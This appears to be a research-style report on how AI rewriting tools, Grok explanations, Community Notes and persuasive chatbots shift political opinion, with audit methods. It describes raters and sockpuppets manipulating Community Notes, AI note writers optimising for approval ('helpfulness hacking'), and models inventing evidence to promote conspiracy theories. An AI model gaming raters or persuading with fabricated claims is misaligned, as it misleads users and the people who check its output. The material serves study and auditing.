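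In its simplest form, the alteration changes an opinion x to f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v, where m is the weight given to the original opinion and v is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. If m is 0.8 and v is 0.7, a post at 0.5 appears as 0.54 and a post at 0.9 appears as 0.86. The effect is the same as giving everyone an extra neighbour who always holds opinion v.

If the AI edited everyone's original opinion once, the average would move by (1 − m)(v − x̄), where x̄ is the average original opinion. This is the one-off bias. Over many rounds, the average settles at a distance from x̄ equal to the one-off bias multiplied by an amplification factor:

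(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The formula holds exactly if everyone is equally stubborn, the AI edits every post, and each person has the same total influence on others, for example when friends influence each other equally. The factor is above 1 only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ.

Suppose λ is 0.3, m is 0.8, v is 0.7 and the average opinion starts at 0.5. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.59, so the lasting shift is about 0.064. The average rises to 0.528 after one round, 0.544 after two and 0.552 after three, and settles near 0.564. It keeps rising after the first round because people write their next posts from opinions that have already moved, and the AI then edits those posts too.

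Stubbornness makes a large difference. With the other numbers unchanged, the results are:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.129 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.033 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.016 |

People who give at least half the weight to their original view dampen the bias instead of amplifying it. As that weight, λ, approaches zero, the average shifts by 0.2 to the AI's neutral point.

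Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on real follower networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users. They estimated the alteration f from Gemma's actual edits and, in the main runs, applied it to every post by 60% of users. Average opinion moved towards the AI's bias. On abortion, the shift reached 8.9 times the one-off bias in the most extreme case.

This ratio can be large even when opinion barely moves, because a large multiple of a tiny bias is still small. In the formula, raising m from 0.8 to 0.98 makes the AI's edits much gentler. The ratio rises from 1.59 to about 2.2, but the lasting shift falls from 0.064 to 0.009.

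The simulations also cannot show that real people would behave this way. The links between users were real, but the researchers generated the opinions and chose the levels of stubbornness. Simulated users averaged whatever their neighbours posted, whereas real readers might distrust polished posts or ignore the other side. The simulations also left out news and conversations away from the platform. Other researchers have found some support for the basic Friedkin–Johnsen model in experiments with people, but the version with an AI editor has not been tested this way. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform.

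### Grok's explanations of abortion posts

An AI can also change how people understand a post after its author has published it. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the chatbot Grok to provide background. Because X had published the feature's instructions, Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce it through the official interface offered by Grok's developer. They chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, each from a different account, and requested five explanations per post. Each explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to classify each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

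For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the position and 4% opposed it. The support bias, meaning the share of claims supporting pro-life posts minus the share supporting pro-choice posts, was 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38) after adjusting for repeated claims about the same post. Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts slightly more often than pro-life ones, by 0.04.

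To find the cause, the researchers removed the feature's four content guidelines one at a time. The cause was the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for unafraid to say what one thinks.) Including it raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it neither bias was statistically significant. A guideline to include scientific evidence led to more claims on both sides, and one to include relevant background led to more neutral claims.

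The guideline does not mention abortion, so its author may not have foreseen the effect. Operators can therefore create a political slant with an instruction that looks unrelated to the topic, as well as with an openly political one. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma that it supported liberal or conservative views, its editing bias shifted towards those views.

The finding about the guideline is better supported than the overall figure of 0.24. The pro-life and pro-choice posts were different texts, so one group may have contained more claims that Grok could back up with facts. But the posts stayed the same when the researchers removed a guideline, so differences between the two groups cannot explain the resulting change. The audit covered one topic, used posts from 2016 and relied on another AI to classify the claims. It did not test whether what Grok wrote changed readers' minds.

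### Testing a tool with mirrored inputs

An assessor can improve on the audit by using mirrored inputs, pairs of texts that differ only in the side they take, such as "The tram will bring customers back to the high street" and "The tram will drive customers away from the high street". Real posts are also useful, because invented ones rarely contain the sarcasm and spelling mistakes that lead to model errors. The assessor should run each text through the tool several times, using the public version's instructions, and include every request users are likely to make, such as "improve this" or "make this more engaging".

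People from both sides can then rate the originals and the rewritten versions from 0 to 100, without knowing which is which. If the rating of the supporter's text changes by s points and the opponent's by o points, then (s + o)/2 measures directional bias and (s − o)/2 measures exaggeration. For example, if a tool moves the supporter's rating from 70 to 80 and the opponent's from 30 to 28, then s is 10 and o is −2, so the directional bias is 4 points towards the tram and the exaggeration is 6 points. Averaging over many pairs limits the effect of any one odd sentence. The assessor should also count the rewrites that change sides and report them separately, since they may not show up in the average.

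The assessor can count how often a tool that explains posts supports and contradicts each side. The counts should be equal only if the two sides' posts are equally accurate. If one resident gives the tram's correct cost and another gives twice that figure, a good explanation should contradict only the second. A rewriting tool should instead preserve what both residents meant, though it could point out the mistake separately.

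If the test finds a bias, the assessor can look for the cause by removing one instruction at a time and rerunning the same inputs. For a tool with four instructions, this means testing five versions, one with the full set and four with one instruction missing. This can miss a cause if two instructions have the same effect, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Testing every combination takes 16 versions, which is still manageable. A bias that remains with all the instructions removed probably comes from the model itself. Outsiders can try mirrored inputs on any tool they can use, but they need access to the operator's instructions to the model to test the effect of removing them.

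The bias is hard to fix. Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction telling the AI to preserve the writer's position, but it did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 3.4 when the AI wrote several versions and another model, trained on readers' ratings, chose the one closest to the writer's own position. However, the chosen versions made writers seem less clear and less confident than the usual AI version did, probably because readers associate those qualities with strong opinions. Writers preferred the AI's text to their own 49% of the time, down from 59%, so a company that makes its writing tool more faithful to writers' positions may lose users to one that doesn't.

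## Labelling misleading claims and unreliable speakers

Labelling tools, unlike rewriting tools, leave the wording of a post unchanged and attach a judgement to the post or its author. If a resident claims that the tram will cost twice its real price, a label can give readers the correct figure and a link to the budget. But anyone who can influence which labels appear can hide a fair correction or pass off a partisan remark as neutral context.

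### How Community Notes chooses notes

On X, volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If a simple majority decided, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, a rule that favours content approved by people who usually disagree with each other. The algorithm models the rating that rater u gives to note n as:

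rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

Here μ is the general leniency of all raters, iᵤ is how much more lenient this rater is than most, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's bias by the note's bias, fₙ, so it is positive when the two lean the same way. Raters never state their politics. The software looks for the values that best reproduce past ratings, and the resulting biases mostly match the left-right political divide. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic rule that a note appears if iₙ exceeds 0.4 and the size of fₙ is below 0.5.

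In a simplified case, μ is 0.2 and all raters are equally lenient and split evenly into two camps, with biases of +1 and −1. If the first camp gives a note 0.8 on average and the second gives it 0.6, then 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.8 and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.6. So iₙ is 0.5 and fₙ is 0.1, which means the note appears.

| | First camp | Second camp | iₙ | fₙ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely liked note | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Appears |
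| Same note, with a third of the second camp rating it 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Withheld |
| Partisan note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Withheld |

The partisan note would fail even if the first camp were nine times larger than the second. Its average rating would then be 0.82, but iₙ would stay at 0.3. This protects the smaller camp, but it also lets a minority block notes. In the second row, a sixth of all raters can block a note that most people in both camps like.

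The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, so that a note cannot succeed with only a few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to each note. The widely liked note would score only 0.26 with ten ratings, and would need 36 to reach 0.4. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undecided notes that had passed every other test in a reconstruction of X's main algorithm. A third of them would have reached the threshold if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Of the older notes in this third, 44% received no ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

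### What the notes achieve

Readers trust community notes, which explain why a post is misleading, somewhat more than flags that give no explanation. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. Some participants saw no fact-checks. For others, each misleading post carried a flag from experts, a flag from ordinary users, or a real community note. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.63 for notes, 0.59 for expert flags and 0.57 for users' flags. Notes therefore seem to be trusted more because of the explanation, not because of who wrote it. They also helped people recognise misleading posts more than either kind of flag did. Trump supporters trusted notes less than Biden supporters did (0.58 against 0.68), but both groups trusted them more than expert flags.

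Notes reduce sharing too, although most arrive late. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, compared posts that received notes with similar posts that did not, and found that reposts fell by 61.2% once a note appeared. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found a fall of 46.1% using a different method. When reposts made before the note appeared are included, the reductions were only 14.9% and 11.6%. In the study by Chuai and colleagues, the median note appeared 18 hours after the post, but posts received half of their first 36 hours' reposts in about six hours. Chuai and colleagues estimate that showing every note after two hours would have cut reposts by 52.3%. Notes were less effective on political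 posts and on posts from influential accounts.

Evidence on accuracy is narrower. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own staff, cites an earlier study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Medical claims can be checked against recognised authorities, so notes on disputed political claims might be less accurate.

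Even an accurate note may worsen affective polarisation. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) found that displaying a note increased anger in the replies by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16%. This does not establish that notes worsen polarisation, because the study measured the language of replies, and people can be angry about a falsehood without disliking a whole party. A platform that counts only reposts would miss the increase in anger and outrage.

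### Blocking notes

Researchers cannot easily tell how many helpful notes X's algorithm withholds, because they do not know which notes are truly helpful or which raters are honest. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, matched the pattern of ratings to X's, and ran X's published code on the simulated data.

In a small trial where everyone rated everything, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes. In the realistic version, where most people rate few notes, it withheld roughly 40% even under favourable conditions (the paper gives 30–40% in one place and over 40% in another). When honest raters differed widely in leniency, it withheld more than 80%. When the notes were strongly partisan, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

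These rates count a near miss as a full error, so they make the system look worse than it is. Under favourable conditions, the published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than those a perfect system would have chosen.

Dishonest raters did far more damage. Truong and colleagues added raters who marked down any note that seemed good enough to publish. Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. X's code removes raters who disagree with the final outcome more than a third of the time. This worked while dishonest raters were rare, but above about 12% they changed the outcomes, so they no longer disagreed often enough to be removed.

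Partisans could suppress notes that favoured the other side by marking down only those notes. This took between 5% and 20% of raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from one side. When honest raters were not polarised, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%, while other notes were unaffected. Users would then see corrections of only one party's claims and might conclude that only that party misleads people.

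The simulation covers the core algorithm and the filter for unreliable raters, but X has other defences. X's data also contain about 1.15 million raters, so 12% of them would be nearly 140,000 people. An attacker targeting a single note needs far fewer, since only the people who rate that note matter.

A sudden fall in the publication rate of one side's notes is a warning sign of an attack. To detect such a fall, an auditor should classify the notes' political leanings independently of the algorithm, because its own estimates of bias become less reliable during an attack.

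### Faking agreement

An attacker may instead want to publish a bad note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) studied how a group could do this by running accounts that appear to belong to opposing camps. If those accounts all support the same note, the algorithm counts this as agreement across the political divide, even though one group controls them all. The researchers, four of whom work for X out of a team of seven, tested the attack on past data and not on the live platform.

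They found that fewer than ten such ratings could push up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold. They estimated the cost at $30.50 per note, based on ten accounts at $3 a month and 50 cents' worth of time. This estimate covers only the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes together, and it recalculates scores without its most active raters.

In response to the research, X added a check based on ratings that it requests from contributors. If the score from these ratings differs too much from the score from all ratings, X does not show the note. Attackers cannot choose which of their accounts X will ask, so if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts. This would raise the cost to about $3,000, which would deter a prankster but perhaps not a government.

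Stricter checks also delay good notes, and Laprevotte proposes a way to reduce this delay. X would publish a note if its ratings were at least as strong as those of five notes it had already published. The comparison covers support, opposition, the number of ratings and the number from strongly partisan raters, each counted separately for the two camps. The note would have to match the earlier notes on all eight counts, and still qualify if one hostile rating were added. It would fail if X had rejected a note with ratings at least as strong. The notes could be about different topics, because only their ratings are compared.

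Laprevotte tested a new rule for publishing notes by replaying the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule published three-quarters of the notes that X had published, plus 35,945 others. When both published a note, the new rule typically did so 0.9 hours sooner. Among contributors whom X had asked at random to rate notes, 85.8% of ratings of the additional notes were favourable, compared with 90.8% for X's published notes as a whole. About a third of the additional notes that the rule published before X's final decision would no longer have qualified on the ratings available at the time of that decision, so a platform would need to keep rechecking them.

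The rule makes it harder to block notes but easier to get them published. When Laprevotte used it alongside X's current system, one established account could block 5.6% of targeted notes, down from 24.4%. However, five accounts could get 17.7% of targeted notes published, up from 4.0%. A platform that adopted the rule would have to decide whether a missing correction or a misleading one does more harm.

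### Notes written by AI

X admitted AI writers in September 2025 to get more notes sooner. Miller and colleagues describe the entry test, which covers an account's 50 most recent practice notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A small model trained on past ratings also predicts whether raters will think the notes address the post's claims without adding opinions. The test does not check whether a note is true, which X leaves to the raters.

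An account that passes gets a daily limit on notes based on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of its notes that raters found helpful, minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the total number of notes it wrote. An account with 24 helpful notes and 4 unhelpful ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 20% and may submit 500 notes a day. An account with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50.

AI's share of published notes grew quickly. In an early count, the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. The R Street Institute put the share at 13.9% for the seven months to March 2026. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May. By June, an AI writer that X itself runs was writing 52% of published notes.

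X says that users, not the platform, control which notes appear. Users still make the final decision, but the company's models now choose many of the posts that get notes and write most of the notes that readers see. A slant in one system could therefore affect a large share of all corrections. X has published the code and prompts for its AI note writer, which helps outsiders look for such a slant.

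Raters mostly like AI notes. R Street found that 18.0% of them appeared, compared with 8.9% of human notes, but people and AI often write about different posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and centrist raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

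A smaller share of the AI's notes appeared (13% against 18%), probably because they tended to arrive later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher.

AI writers are weaker at judging whether a post needs a note. In half of the cases where raters marked an AI note as unhelpful, they said the post did not need one. R Street describes a note that correctly identified the origin of a cartoon character under a post that was only a joke.

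### Pleasing raters and wearing them out

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several X employees, gave an early warning about the risks of AI notes. It described "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI learns to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that raters approve of even when the notes are wrong. It also warned that notes could become bland, since inoffensive wording is a safe way to satisfy both camps.

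X's AI note writer is strongly optimised for good ratings. X trained one of its two models on what raters had previously found helpful. Each model drafts up to three notes, and the software submits the one with the best predicted ratings. It can then delete the note after only three ratings if the note seems likely to fail. Other steps support accuracy. The models search for sources, and a further check compares images in posts with images in the cited pages.

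Approval could rise while the accuracy of published notes falls. Suppose 90 of a writer's 100 drafts are accurate, and raters approve 60% of accurate notes and 20% of inaccurate ones. The writer gets 54 accurate notes and 2 inaccurate ones published, so about 4% of the published notes are wrong. If more polished writing raises approval of the inaccurate notes to 50%, the writer gets 59 notes published instead of 56 and earns a larger quota, but over 8% of the published notes are wrong.

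It is unknown whether this is happening. R Street, Miller and colleagues, and Li and Bakker all base their comparisons on volunteers' ratings, which cannot reveal errors that the volunteers missed. Experts could check a random sample of published notes without knowing which ones AI wrote. An assessor should also count deleted notes, because X's writer deletes many of its failing notes before raters have formally rejected them.

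AI writers could also produce more notes than volunteers can rate. R Street calculates that AI notes have so far needed 304 ratings for each one that appeared, while human notes needed 908. But the quotas limit each account rather than the total. If all 19 of the outside and X-run accounts active in June had the maximum quota, they could submit 9,500 notes a day, at least four times as many as people wrote daily in early 2026. A writer that submitted more notes than people had time to rate might still keep its quota, because the hit rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

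The evidence that AI drives out human writers is weak. R Street found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. Indicator reported that the number of active authors had already begun to fall in 2025. New authors had started leaving sooner even before AI writers arrived. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) warns that AI may affect participation but leaves the question to future research.

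Miller and colleagues found that 42% of posts with a published note had notes only from AI. They take this to mean that people saw the AI's note, liked it and felt no need to write another. It could equally mean that people have stopped bothering to write notes. X could find out by delaying AI notes on a random selection of posts and counting how many people write their own. This matters because another 30% of posts had notes only from people, and those corrections would be lost if people gave up.

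Asking people to improve AI drafts has not solved these problems. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines a feature of this kind that X introduced in February 2026. Revisions made notes more helpful, but only 1.8% of these collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. Collaborative notes had a median of only five raters, who were more polarised than raters elsewhere. Nearly half of the suggestions contained nothing verifiable. The comparison is not entirely fair, because three-quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other notes and may have been harder to correct.

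### Underlining loaded language

Community Notes has produced years of public data, but the case that Forethought's proposed rhetoric highlighters and reliability scores could cause harm is based mainly on argument and on evidence from related tools.

A highlighter could mislead readers even if every phrase it underlined were loaded. Suppose two candidates each use 100 loaded phrases in a debate, and the software underlines 80 of the first candidate's and 40 of the second's. Viewers would think the first candidate is twice as manipulative. This could happen if the model flags "vanity project" when opponents of a tram line use it but doesn't flag "lifeline" when supporters do. Tsirtsis and colleagues found directional bias in rewriting tools, which makes such errors plausible, but they did not test highlighters.

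To test whether software flags loaded language fairly, an assessor can give it mirrored speeches that use equally strong language for opposite sides. The assessor should count both the loaded phrases it misses and the fair ones it flags. The software should not be expected to flag two candidates equally often, because one may really use more loaded language.

Speakers can also learn to avoid the flags. A campaign could run its leaflet through the highlighter and reword it until nothing is underlined, but keep its misleading selection of facts. The highlighter would still flag a resident who writes angrily about a dangerous crossing without such help. Over time, it might reward calm wording more than honesty.

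Readers may then treat strong language as evidence of falsehood, even though a phrase like "a disgraceful waste of £40 million" may give the correct cost. Suppose readers believe 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and highlighting lowers these figures to 70% and 40%. They believe fewer false claims, but they are no better at telling true claims from false ones. Tests of highlighters should therefore include true claims in strong language and false claims in calm language. The trust experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues suggests that a short explanation of each flag would be better than an underline alone.

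### Scoring speakers

A reliability score is riskier than a note because it affects how people judge everything a speaker says. If a politician makes 50 checkable claims about the economy, 45 of them true, and 50 about crime, 25 of them true, the overall score is 70%. A reader who relies on it will be too sceptical of the economic claims, 90% of which are true, and too trusting of the claims about crime. Separate scores for each subject would help, but each would be based on fewer claims.

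Small samples make reliability scores very imprecise. If a checker samples 20 of the politician's claims at random and 14 are true, the score is 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. A rival who scores 80% on a sample of the same size may be no more reliable. Displaying the two scores without their margins of error would encourage voters to see a difference that could easily be due to chance.

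Politicians can raise their scores without becoming more honest. The politician in the example would reach 85% by adding 100 trivial truths, such as the date of the next council meeting. A scorer can prevent this by giving important claims more weight, but somebody then has to decide which claims are important. Politicians can also avoid a low score by being vague or saying nothing, which the Italian politicians tended to do after fact-checkers corrected them. A scorer should therefore report how many checkable claims each person makes, so that readers can see when a high score is based on very few.

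Rival scorers could give the same politician very different scores without making any factual errors. For example, one that checks only economic claims might give a score of 90%, while one that checks only claims about crime might give 50%. If each party promotes the scorer that suits it, supporters on both sides will have what looks like objective proof that their opponents lie, which could deepen affective polarisation. This is a prediction, but the distrust of fact-checkers that it depends on already exists. Chuai and colleagues cite surveys in which 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought fact-checkers were biased.

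Scorers can limit this by announcing in advance how they will choose claims, publishing every claim they check, and letting speakers challenge a verdict. A platform could also apply a bridging rule and display a score only if people from both camps accept it as fair. This rule would probably keep many scores hidden, just as the need for agreement leaves most Community Notes unpublished. The speakers whose honesty people dispute most would be the least likely to have a score displayed.

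## Informing and correcting people in conversation

A chatbot can respond to each person's reasons, whereas a label gives every reader the same few words. If a resident suspects that the council has hidden the tram's real cost, a chatbot can ask why, look up the budget and answer point by point. It could use the same skill to convince another resident of a cover-up that never happened. Researchers have measured both kinds of persuasion, sometimes with the same model.

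### Correcting a false belief

According to influential theories, conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and therefore resist evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

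Belief fell by about 20%, even among people with deeply held beliefs, and the effect was still there two months later. Costello and colleagues published corrected data in September 2026, and the main results are now based on 2,044 believers. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

To find out why the conversations worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one ingredient at a time. Belief fell by these amounts on a scale from 0 to 100:

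| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so the framing may still have a small effect. In a second experiment, conversations with GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in the control group, and a single message tailored to the person lowered it by 11.8. Correction seems to work mainly by giving people relevant counter-evidence, and it doesn't need a long or friendly conversation.

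A chatbot can also lower belief in conspiracy theories when it has little evidence to give. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to the model lowered people's belief in their own conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts did.

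Almost nothing was known about the gunman in the Trump case, so the model relied less on evidence and more on open questions and advice not to jump to conclusions. That advice was sensible at the time, but it would also lower belief in a plot that later proved real. Two months later, people who had talked to the model about the first attempt on Trump were less suspicious about a second one, but the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks later.

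### Planting a false belief

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Using unsure people makes the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

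| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

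The models were allowed to lie in every row except the third. Most of them were about as effective at instilling false beliefs as at correcting them, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o made no measurable difference. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o presented invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation rebutted the false claims.

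People who heard GPT-4o argue for a conspiracy also rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than did people who heard it argue against one. With the safeguards removed, their trust in AI rose slightly more too. An operator who judged the two versions by user ratings would therefore have preferred the misleading one.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at increasing belief in conspiracy theories, but left it almost as effective at reducing such belief. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the instruction. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried in only 21% of conversations, and belief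 fell by 14 points on average.

Developers can therefore build a model that is better at correcting people than at misleading them, although most of the models in the experiments were not. Those models are no longer the newest, so an assessor should test the model a tool now uses. An instruction to make only true claims can prevent accidental harm and stop outsiders from misusing a tool, but a dishonest operator can leave it out.

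Nobody knows how long the planted beliefs would have lasted, because Costello and colleagues, for ethical reasons, immediately told participants that the AI had misled them and had it correct its false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, few people would get an immediate, personal correction from the source that had misled them.

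### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and most political questions have no single correct answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, across 707 political issues. They measured, in points out of 100, how much more people agreed with the model's side afterwards than a control group did. They also used AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

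Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.

Post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training, could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would change minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, which is close to the older GPT-4o's effect. Someone with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without any of the large companies' safeguards.

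Of eight strategies, supplying plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their experiences, did worse than the plain instruction. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

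Across all the models, 81% of claims were accurate, but the changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most, in open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using the newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
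| Telling models to argue with facts | +2.3 on average | −16 in the newer GPT-4o |

The errors may be a by-product of this pressure to persuade rather than what makes the chatbots persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude made the fewest false claims of the three newer models that complied, yet it raised belief the most. One explanation for the errors, quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, is that a model that needs a huge number of facts will eventually run out of good ones. If the errors are only a by-product, a developer could make a chatbot much more accurate without making it much less persuasive.

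The Science News article also describes an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, in which more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that these conversations shifted people's preferences. The shifts were largest among people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate and in conversations about policies instead of personality. Chatbots that supported candidates on the right made more false claims than those that supported candidates on the left. A company that sold the same model to both campaigns might therefore misinform one side's audience more than the other's, even if it treated the campaigns identically.

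Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with several groups of people. AI moved opinions on British policies by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Practising against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

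The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Its replies shrank from nearly 300 words to 55, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from making many claims in a short time. Halving the replies did not weaken corrections of conspiracy beliefs, but those shorter conversations still contained about 18 claims, all aimed at the reasons each person had given. A tool for correcting errors may therefore be almost as effective when it is brief, and its users would have fewer claims to check.

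### Why giving facts is not a safeguard

A council's tram chatbot can mislead people even if it argues only with facts, because its selection of facts can be one-sided, as with the six in the tram's favour. Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations in which the AI's claims were most accurate. When GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy in these conversations, it still raised belief by 11.5 points in its standard form and by 5.1 points under the truth-only instruction.

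The number of claims is another problem. A listener who needed two minutes to check each of 37 claims would need 74 minutes to check a conversation that lasted about 14 minutes. If each claim had a 90% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 37 were right would be about 2% (0.9³⁷).

People don't reliably notice which claims are wrong. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that their conversation partner had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. An assessor therefore cannot rely on user complaints to find a chatbot's errors.

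AI fact-checks can leave people worse informed. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people political headlines with fact-checks from a popular language model. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. People believed true headlines less when the model mistakenly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it labelled them uncertain.

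This result depends heavily on how often the checker is wrong. Suppose a "false" label lowers belief in a headline by 20 points. A checker that labels 20% of true headlines false would lower average belief in true headlines by 4 points, while one that labels 2% of them false would lower it by 0.4 points. Later models that make fewer mistakes should therefore do less harm in total, though each mistake could do more harm if people trust a better checker more.

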